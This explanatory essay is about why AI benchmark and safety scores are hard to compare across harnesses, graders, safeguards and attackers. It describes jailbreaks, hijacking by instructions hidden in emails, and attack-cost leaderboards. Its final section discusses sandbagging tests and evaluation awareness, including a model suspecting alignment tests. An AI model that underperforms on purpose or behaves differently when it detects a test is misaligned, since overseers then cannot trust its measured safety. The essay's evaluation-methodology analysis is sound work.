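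Placing a model roughly is easier than predicting its score exactly. Terminal-Bench's creators ran many models in one fixed scaffold, Terminus 2, and those runs can be used to check ability estimates from mixed scaffolds. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.974 between the fixed-scaffold and mixed-scaffold estimates. That figure is somewhat inflated because the mixed data also contained the Terminus 2 runs. Bulut removed those runs and still got 0.95 for 25 models. A correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 31% of the spread between models, since √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. That is accurate enough to tell a leading model from an average one, but often not to rank the leading models.

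### Stronger models and tuned harnesses

Models with public weights are in one respect the best reference models, because any developer can run them inside its own harness and a saved copy doesn't change. Kapoor and colleagues found that companies sometimes replace the model behind a hosted service without notice. That would make a harness's profile inaccurate, just as a new batch of ink makes a printer's profile inaccurate.

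But developers mostly want to convert scores for new models that are stronger than any with public weights. There may also be few existing results to build on. In Costa's sample, none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR time horizon.

A conversion for such a model has to continue the fitted line beyond the data. The usual formula for the error of a single prediction is

error = s √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / ((n − 1)d²)]

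Here s is the typical distance of the reference models from the line, n is their number, x̄ and d are the average and standard deviation of their scores in the first harness, and x₀ is the new model's score there. With 30 reference models, the error is 1.02s for an average model and 1.16s for one three standard deviations above average. The calculated increase is small, but the formula assumes that the line stays straight and that the new model behaves like the reference models.

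On CORE-Bench Hard, a harness's average effect on three models did not predict its effect on a fourth. HAL's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares four Claude models in two harnesses, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code changed the three older models' scores by +13, +18 and −9 points, an average of about 7. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, so adding 7 points predicts 49% in Claude Code, but it scored 78%.

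The team offers two possible reasons, which would affect a profile differently. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hinder stronger ones. The effect would then depend on ability, and a curve could capture it, but only if some of the reference models were strong enough to show where the curve bends. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Reference models from other developers would then never show the effect, however strong they were.

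The effect of scoring can also change as models improve. When the team checked Opus 4.5's work by hand, its score rose from 78% to 95%, mainly because the automatic grader had rejected correct answers. Most of these faults went unnoticed when the best agents scored around 20%. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's page on HAL's website, gives a manually corrected score only for that one entry, so comparing it with the others would mix two scoring rules.

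Tuning a model and harness together can make the converted score misleading even when the profile is accurate. Suppose A's harness adds 3 points to every reference model but 10 to A's own model, because A trained the two together. The conversion subtracts 3 points and credits the other 7 to the model. Those 7 points are real for a customer who will use the model in that harness, but the converted score is too high for someone who wants to put the model into a different product. A would have to run its own model in at least one harness it had not tuned, because no set of outside reference models can reveal the difference.

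HAL's founders had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so that one scaffold could work for all models. After the Opus 4.5 result, the team wrote that this assumption might no longer hold and began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit particular models.

### Every Eval Ever as a profile file

If evaluators did measure a harness, they would need somewhere to record the result. The nearest thing to a standard file is the format from Every Eval Ever, the project that keeps both of LLaMA's MMLU scores. Batzner and colleagues developed it with feedback from about 150 researchers. Each record describes one evaluation of one model and has four main parts:

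- the source, including who ran the test and whether they also developed the model
- the model, and the hosting service or software that ran it
- settings such as temperature and, for agents, the tools and test environment
- the results, with the name of each measure, its range, its uncertainty and whether a higher number is better

An optional second file holds the prompt, output and score for every task. Contributors may leave most fields blank, because a strict format would exclude most published results. IBM Research, one of the organisations behind the project, says the aim is to keep valuable data in the system. Nobody can delete or quietly overwrite a record once the project has accepted it.

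Blank fields are common. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 formats that the results came from:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Source of the benchmark data | 96% |
| Name of the measure | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Hosting service | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |

The settings that describe the harness are among those most often missing from evaluation records. Even a complete record would only describe the harness, not provide a way to convert its scores. An ICC profile can also hold background information, but it includes the curves, matrices or tables that convert colours. Every Eval Ever stores background information and has no dedicated place for a conversion.

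Occasionally a description is all that a conversion needs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is an example. Some programs average the model's error over tokens and others over words, which gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text. Both figures come from the same total error, so anyone who knows the two counts can convert exactly:

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens / words)

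Most harness differences, however, change what the model does. A record might show that one developer allowed 10 million tokens and another 50 million, or that one used SeeAct and the other Browser-Use. The difference in score can't be calculated from those entries, so someone has to measure it by running models in both harnesses.

Matching descriptions do not guarantee matching behaviour either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of Stanford's HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones. On one benchmark, the same HELM recipe selected different examples because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official outputs from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced answers. The records revealed these discrepancies but did not always show their causes when hosting details were missing.

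The task-by-task files could still provide data for a profile where contributors have run the same models in two harnesses. The profile would also need to list the versions of both harnesses, the reference models and their scores, the fitted conversion, the benchmarks and score range that the conversion covers, and its error on models left out of the fit.

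## Running every model on one harness instead

A profile for a harness would take dozens of reference models to build and could still be wrong for the newest models. Evaluators could avoid converting scores by running every model in the same harness.

sRGB is a precedent for this in colour. Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed it in 1996 and based it on the typical computer monitor of the time. Screen makers built their products to match it, and software came to treat pictures without a profile as sRGB. Two devices that follow sRGB can exchange colour values directly, but pictures stored as ordinary sRGB cannot contain the strongest red that a Display P3 screen can show.

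A shared harness can likewise hide some of a model's abilities. Unlike sRGB, which leaves out the same colours for everyone, a harness may hold one model back much more than another.

### Three claims and the harness each needs

In its playbook of May 2026 for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to fit the claim that the test should support. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

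| Claim | Recommended harness | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared conditions, the cost and any known limitations |
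| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand an attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack from a stated type of attacker | Which safeguards were on, and how much effort the attacker could spend |

The choice of harness, like the choice of rendering intent, depends on the purpose. An out-of-gamut red has no single correct replacement until someone states what the picture is for. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standardised SEAL scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The SEAL score is the right one to compare with other models' SEAL scores, while the Claude Code score is better evidence of what the model can do. Comparing the 55.4% with another model's SEAL score would serve neither purpose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in SEAL, so a 5-point gain from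 a better harness could have moved the last of them to first place.

OpenAI allows comparisons between systems that each run in their own best set-up, as long as the evaluator labels them that way. These comparisons are useful to customers who will buy a model and its tools together.

### What a shared harness removes

Suppose a score is the sum of a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction between them. If models A and B run in the same harness, the difference between their scores is

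A − B = (model A − model B) + (interaction A − interaction B)

Running every model on one harness cancels the harness's overall effect without any reference models. If the harness adds 10 points to every score, the differences between models stay the same. Interactions between model and harness don't cancel, so a harness that helps some models more than others still affects the comparison. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts a locked harness as a valid way to rank models, but only for that harness.

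When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard switched from the SWE-Agent scaffold to its own general-purpose one on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Claude led by 22 points on both scaffolds. Someone who saw only the second pair of scores would badly underestimate both models but get the gap right. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points in the same switch, so its distance from the other two changed.

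Running every model on one harness also removes small differences that readers easily miss, such as which tasks counted. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of trouble with the test environments. CAISI uses 489. A model that solved 75% of the 477 tasks and failed the other 23 would score 71.6% on the full set.

### What a shared harness can hide

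GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves the information relevant to the task as the session grows longer. A shared harness without compaction would therefore understate what GPT-5.5 can do in a long attack. The comparison would favour a model that rarely fills its memory, because that model would lose little without compaction.

Even a short prompt can have this effect. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without Z.ai's prompt. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%, but gives no mathematical advice, so part of the gain may come from answers that are easier to grade. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, about level with the four other models in CAISI's table. A 5% drop would have put it last on all three tests if the other scores had stayed the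 same. CAISI does not say whether the other models also received the prompt.

Training can make a model dependent on one scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) tested models fine-tuned (trained further) for software work, and each did worse in at least one scaffold it had not been trained in. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B solved 49.7% of tasks in a scaffold called OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. A model trained on a mixture of scaffolds scored 50.8% in Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. This is a problem for evaluators, who often use mini-swe-agent to compare models fairly. It gives every model the same simple command line, but some models have been trained far more with other tools.

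Picking a harness that no model developer owns doesn't solve the problem either. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect constraints, ran models in two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Cline. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline. The top model also changed, from GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode to GPT-5.4 in Cline.

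The shared harness also has to communicate with every model, and many evaluators use one common programming interface for this. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, through MiniMax's own interface than through the common one. Epoch AI, which cites that figure, advises evaluators to use the interface that suits each model. Evaluators who did this would share slightly less of the harness to make the comparison fairer.

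### Do models need their own developers' tools?

Any shared harness would be a serious handicap if models reliably performed better in their developers' own harnesses. The evidence is mixed. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested four models on simulated office work, in both their developers' own harnesses and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The developers' harnesses raised the success rate by 2 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 for GPT-5.4. When both harnesses also supplied detailed instructions for the work, the gains shrank to between 1 and 6 points. Much of the handicap therefore came from missing instructions, which a shared harness could provide.

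*SWE Atlas* (2026) also found notable gains when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved from mini-swe-agent to Codex CLI and Claude Code. The models made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls with those tools, which may partly explain the gains.

Other tests found no consistent advantage for the model developer's own harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), in which models try to improve a harness, compared five models on four tasks. The developer's own harness beat OpenCode in 10 of the 20 comparisons and mini-swe-agent in 6. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 everyday work tasks. All three versions of GPT-5.6 did worse in OpenAI's Codex than in at least four of the other harnesses.

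Yao and colleagues also measured how much models lose by sharing a harness. They used some tasks to choose either one harness for all ten models or a separate one for each, then compared the two approaches on other tasks. Separate harnesses changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but they raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points, which matters more to someone who needs finished work. So the average loss from sharing a well-chosen harness was small, at least on these tasks. Individual models can still lose a lot, and a badly chosen harness can be much worse. Kimi K3 ranked joint third of the ten models in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code.

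### Several harnesses, curves and costs

OpenAI would prefer to build a special harness for every system and task, but considers this impractical. Its compromise is a small set of harnesses, fixed in advance, as METR does with its two main scaffolds. The evaluator then has to decide how to combine the results. Two models from Yao and colleagues' experiment show how much that can matter:

| Rule | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
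|---|---|---|
| OpenCode only | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| Claude Code only | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| Average of all seven harnesses | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| Best of all seven harnesses | 69.5 | 69.5 |

A model's average score across harnesses is more useful to someone who does not know which harness they will use, while its best score is more useful to someone who can try several and keep the one that works best. The best score also comes closer to measuring what the model can do.

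Three harnesses may be enough for the second purpose. In the same experiment, for every model, the best score from OpenCode, OpenClaw and Claude Code was within 1.5 points of the best score from all seven harnesses. With OpenCode alone, the largest shortfall was 2.6 points. But these three are easy to pick after seeing the results, and another benchmark might need a different three.

Taking the best of several scores also rewards luck. If three harnesses suit a model equally well and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With seven harnesses, it will be about 2.7 points too high. Giving every developer the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer, but the scores are still inflated. As with other settings, it is better to choose the harness on one set of tasks and report the score on another. CAISI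 already does this when it looks for the attack that works best against each model.

Evaluators also need a way to choose the set. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could help. For each model and benchmark, it divides a harness's score by the best score any harness achieved with that model, counting only runs that finished properly. It then averages these ratios over the benchmarks and takes the geometric mean over the models. A harness that reaches 90% of the best result with one model and 40% with another gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, whereas an ordinary average would give 65%. The measure penalises a harness that fails badly with one model. OpenCode came first among the four harnesses tested and also had the highest average score in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues warn that the order of the other harnesses depends on the models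 and benchmarks chosen.

Even with a fixed harness, evaluators must choose a budget, and a single limit can favour one model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort instead of giving one score. Such curves can cross. If model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million, while model B scores 30% and 60%, A does better with the smaller budget and B with the larger. Each developer defines its own effort levels, so tokens or dollars make a better horizontal axis for comparing models. However, a curve doesn't show how the scaffold affects scores, and each extra point requires another run of the benchmark.

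Evaluators can also report the cost of each success:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that solves a task 10% of the time at $2 an attempt costs $20 per success, while one that solves it 60% of the time at $15 an attempt costs $25. OpenAI recommends measuring cost per success partly because a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to keep trying. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, uses this measure and reports that GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. The measure makes sense only when the user can recognise a success, since otherwise someone has to check all the failures too.

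Cost also depends on the harness. Yao and colleagues paid almost three times as much to run GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and the model completed fewer tasks in full. Reporting cost per solved task therefore reveals an expensive harness, but it cannot replace running every model on a shared one.

### Who would run the tests

Developers could share a harness without giving up control of their models. They would agree on methods for a group of public benchmarks, test their current and older models with those methods, and publish the scores in a report they all sign. This would be quick to set up, and rivals would have a reason to check one another's work. But each developer would still run its own tests and have an incentive to favour methods that suit its models.

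Neutral testers would remove that conflict. A developer could give an outside organisation access to a model at least a week before release, and the organisation would publish the results on launch day. It could run the model in both the standard harness and the developer's own, and publish both scores. It could also run one developer's private benchmarks on other companies' models without revealing the tasks. Its funding would have to be independent enough that no single developer could pressure it.

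This arrangement partly existed by late 2026, with CAISI and METR testing models from several developers in fixed set-ups. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models METR evaluated that year. These tests cover only some benchmarks, and developers still produce most of the scores in their launch tables.

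Government institutes have agreed on advice rather than a shared harness. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from their international network. The network plans further guidance on agents, whose scores depend most on the harness. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes joint work by nine of the network's participants on how to test agents.

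The largest developers have started to plan a standards body of their own. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that it is modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, and that the plans include standards for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors.

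The founders had not decided whether the body would run tests itself, according to a Chinese account of the plan by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to join the first round. The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. If it adopted a common harness for its three founders, their scores would be easier to compare with one another, but not with those of DeepSeek or Z.ai.

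## Whether safety scores can share a scale

A common harness would make capability scores easier to compare, but safety scores also depend on who attacks the model and with how much effort, which safeguards are on, who grades the answers, and whether the result is an average or a worst case.

### Attackers, safeguards and graders

Two evaluators could publish very different safety scores for the same model if one spent more steps improving its attack prompts than the other. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes early results from PRISM Eval, a company whose tool improves attack prompts automatically. The tool raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

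Attackers can also have a harness. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts built one that reused a single attack pattern across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. If a weaker attacker had failed, that would have supported only a narrower claim about the safeguards. But OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

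Safeguards complicate the conversion of safety scores. In a capability test, evaluators want to remove the harness's effect on the score. Filters that block dangerous requests or answers are also outside the model, but in a safety test they are often part of what people want to measure. A conversion that removed their effect would be useless to a customer who wants to know how safe the finished product is. Partly for this reason, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of results, lists bare models separately from complete systems, and the same model can appear in both lists with different grades.

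Someone also has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and that is often less clear than whether a program passes its tests. Most large safety tests leave the decision to AI graders. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied nine AI models that rated social media comments for hatefulness by answering ten questions about each. They used a relative of the Rasch model from item response theory (IRT):

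log-odds of a higher rating = hatefulness − question difficulty − grader's threshold − step

The "step" accounts for the different answers on the rating scale. If graders differed only in their thresholds, evaluators could correct for a lenient or strict grader by adding a constant. But 30 of the 90 combinations of grader and question departed significantly from that pattern, as did 82 of the 126 combinations of grader and targeted group. These models graded comments written by people, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a model grades another model's answers.

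Whether a score reports the average or the worst case can matter even more. Suppose an evaluator sends two systems 1,000 harmful requests, ten on each of 100 topics. System A answers all ten requests on one topic and refuses the rest. System B answers one request on each of ten topics and refuses the rest. Both systems answer 1% of the requests overall, but on its worst topic System A answers 100% and System B answers 10%.

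| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the worst topic | 100% | 10% |
| Topics with at least one failure | 1 | 10 |

System A fails 1% of the time overall, and it fails completely on one topic. If that topic is biological weapons, the complete failure matters more than the average. Systems A and B have the same average but different worst cases, so no formula can calculate the worst case from the average.

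The average is even less informative when someone can repeat a request. If a third system had an independent 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it received any request, its average would also be 1%. Someone who sent it the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer, whereas system A would refuse all 100 times on 99 of the 100 topics.

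### Three models in every order

Ordinary test settings can change a safety ranking even when nobody attacks the models. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five safety-related benchmarks, in 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method (written answers or answer probabilities).

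For each pair of models, they counted the settings in which the first model scored higher (N₊) and those in which the second did (N₋), and calculated

share of reversals = min(N₊, N₋) / N

where N is the number of settings. The share is 0 if one model never loses to the other, and 0.5 if each wins half the time.

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest share of reversals for any pair | Orderings of the three models, out of 6 |
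|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing safe requests that sound dangerous | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. One ranking appeared only with the most random answers, but the other five still appeared when Li and colleagues kept to more conventional settings. A conversion that preserves the order of scores cannot undo these reversals.

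Fixing the scoring method stabilised the model ranking on TruthfulQA but not on ToxiGen. When Li and colleagues looked only at the TruthfulQA results that used probabilities, the models ranked in the same order in all 12 settings. On ToxiGen, the same restriction left three orderings, and one pair of models still swapped places in 5 of the 12 settings. Evaluators who want a stable ranking may therefore have to fix the prompt as well.

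In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested the Qwen model with three widely used evaluation packages: EleutherAI's, Stanford's HELM and AISI's Inspect. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ under nominally identical settings. But the packages measured somewhat different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of complete answers, while Inspect compared those of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the gap cannot be attributed to the software alone.

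The main experiment has limits too. The models were small, and larger ones might be more stable. Li and colleagues also compressed the models to run on a consumer graphics card, but compression was probably not the main cause of the reversals, since a check with uncompressed models gave the same order in 17 of 18 comparisons. The tally counts a reversal of a fraction of a point the same as one of 20 points. Each benchmark had fewer than 300 questions, so some reversals could be due to chance. None of the five benchmarks measures how well a model withstands a determined attacker.

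### One model, several kinds of safety

CAISI did include attacks in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It tried *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and *hijacking* attacks, which hide instructions in material such as an email that the model reads while working for someone else. CAISI got very different results from one test to the next:

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
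|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests in both cases |
| Developing software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks | Never refused |
| Hijacking with public attacks | 4 malicious goals, 3 ways of delivering the attack, best of 31 attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | 1 goal and 1 way of delivering the attack, 5 runs | Held out longer than other open-weight models but less long than closed US models |

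The tests are small, so one request out of 30 changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. If the ten exploit tasks are a fair sample, zero refusals would still be compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 26%, since a model with that rate would refuse none of the ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the contrast between the first two rows, though. The 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and CAISI infers that GLM-5.2's safeguards may not prevent help with cyber attacks when a request states no such purpose. Helping with a request like that is not always wrong, because security staff also develop exploits to test their own systems. A refusal rate on the exploit tasks therefore measures how cautious a model is, and people can reasonably disagree about how cautious it should be.

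The comparison with US models also involves different safeguards. CAISI tested the closed models with the filters that their developers provide to the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as someone who downloaded it would probably run it. This is a sensible comparison of what users can get, but it does not separate the models from their filters. People who run an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals, and tests that use only prompts will not reveal this.

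Putting all these results on a single IRT scale would mean assuming that a model with more ability has a better chance on every task. Safety tests can break that assumption because the same behaviour may be right in one test and wrong in another. In AISI's account of the third joint exercise by government institutes, an agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, but fails a harmless task if it refuses. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the malicious tasks and 0% on the harmless ones. Making a model more cautious can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions.

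Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites recent studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

An overall safety score would then depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one model scores 90 for refusing malicious requests, 0 for caution in agent tasks and 100 for resisting hijacking, while another scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, the first model leads 63 to 60. If caution in agent tasks counts double, it trails 47.5 to 60. A bank that uses an agent to read its email and a regulator worried about cyber attacks would have good reasons to choose different weights.

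### Grades set against reference systems

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark comes closest to giving safety scores a shared reference. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 private test prompts per language and covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate. Each test is a single prompt and a single answer. A group of AI graders decides which answers break the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends mostly on a ratio:

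relative score = system's share of violating answers / reference's share of violating answers

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the one with more violations as the reference. At least two such models therefore always earn a "Good" or better.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers violate the rules |
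| Very Good | No more than half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

The same graders mark the reference and the system under test, which *AILuminate* argues substantially reduces the effect of grader error on the grades. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1% of a system's answers and 2% of the reference's violate the rules, for a relative score of 0.5. If the graders miss a fifth of the violations in both, the measured shares are 0.8% and 1.6%, and the ratio is still 0.5. But if they instead wrongly flag 3% of the safe answers, the shares become 3.97% and 4.94%. The ratio rises to 0.80, and the grade falls from "Very Good" to "Good".

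MLCommons designed its graders to avoid missing violations, so wrongly flagged answers are the more common problem here. According to the paper, the margin of error can span several grades. The ratio still helps in the example because it rises by only 60%, while the system's own share of violations almost quadruples.

The reference will also change as small open models improve. If the reference's share of violations halved, a system's relative score could rise from 0.9 to 1.8, dropping its grade from "Good" to "Fair" without any change in its behaviour. That may be a reasonable way to raise standards, but grades from different years would not be comparable unless MLCommons kept testing the old reference models too.

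MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft version of the benchmark that adds jailbreaks, gives results for 39 unnamed systems. Its grade boundaries are 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% violating answers, which implies that about 15.4% of the reference's answers were violating. Under attack, 29 systems scored one grade lower than in ordinary use, six scored two grades lower, and four kept their grade. Five of the six fell from "Good" to "Poor".

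Even the jailbreak version does not measure the worst case, because it uses the same attacks on every model. *AILuminate* acknowledges that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular model would succeed much more often. MLCommons says its benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can reveal problems but cannot show that a system is safe.

### Developers and governments testing the same models

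Developers have also tried to compare safety by testing one another's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, after both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with four of its own models but did not present the results as exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better.

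One test checked whether a user could persuade a model to break the instructions of the company that deployed it. Human testers had found conversations that did this by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to the Claude models. The Claude models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but the test may have missed weaknesses that only they had. Attacks found this way would make poor shared tasks, because they favour every developer except the one whose models the testers attacked.

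Another test revealed errors in the grading. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations and reported how well the model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. On a single question, a model that resisted 18 variations completely and gave in completely to two would average 90%, but score 0 on its worst tenth. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. Staff who read the answers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the AI grader. It tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it, and Claude gave more of those. Dividing by a reference model's score would not have removed this error, because it was larger for one developer's models than for another's.

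The two companies' models also differed in how often they answered when unsure of a fact. On some of the tests for made-up answers, Claude declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. The ranking can then depend on whether the error rate is calculated over all questions or only those answered. Suppose model A answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, and model B answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. A has the lower error rate over all questions (15% against 30%) but the higher one over the questions it answers (a half against a third).

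Government institutes have had more success agreeing on a result, at least on simple tests. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore. The teams shared their code and output and traced the gap to limits on answer length and how their programs read the answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test that measures whether a model makes up answers, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the teams deliberately used different prompts.

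The institutes did not need a conversion for the mathematics test because they could find and remove the causes of the difference. They could do this because they all had the same model and were willing to share code. Rival developers would find both conditions harder to meet.

The third joint exercise, on agents, was closer to the safety tests that developers now publish. It used 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Two AI judges marked every run, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The discrepancy rate was the share of tasks on which a judge and a person disagreed about whether the agent had passed. This is a useful check on the judges, but it could make them look more accurate than they are, because the annotators could see the judges' verdicts while making their own.

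FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, expresses robustness in dollars instead of grades or percentages. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that it ran one automated attack toolkit against four developers' models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 across all fields and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000.

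Like METR's hours of human work, dollars have a meaning outside the test. The scale also measures something close to the worst case, which an average failure rate does not. But the prices apply to one toolkit used by an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many of these jailbreaks. PRISM Eval's early results suggest that techniques that work on one system are often less effective on another, so a different toolkit might change the models' ranking as well as the prices. The scale also has a ceiling, so it cannot show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

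### Evaluation awareness

Unlike a colour patch, a model may recognise that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Evaluators call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

Apollo looked for this when it tested GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. It told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% to 100%. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of Apollo's counterfactuals.

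The model's behaviour was reassuring, but the signs of awareness make the result harder to interpret, even though they do not prove that the model would have behaved worse if unaware. The difference between 52% and 0% also suggests that the scenario itself revealed that it was a test. A sandbagging test has to include some reason to sandbag, and the model may recognise the test from that reason.

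The effect on a comparison is easy to work out in a simple case. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, its measured rate of bad behaviour is

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware

Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they are unaware of a test and never when they are aware. If the first recognises half of the tests and the second recognises 90%, their measured rates are 5% and 1%. The second model looks five times safer, although the two would behave identically in real use. Correcting the scores would require knowing what share of tests each model recognises and how often it misbehaves when aware and when unaware. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to that share, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

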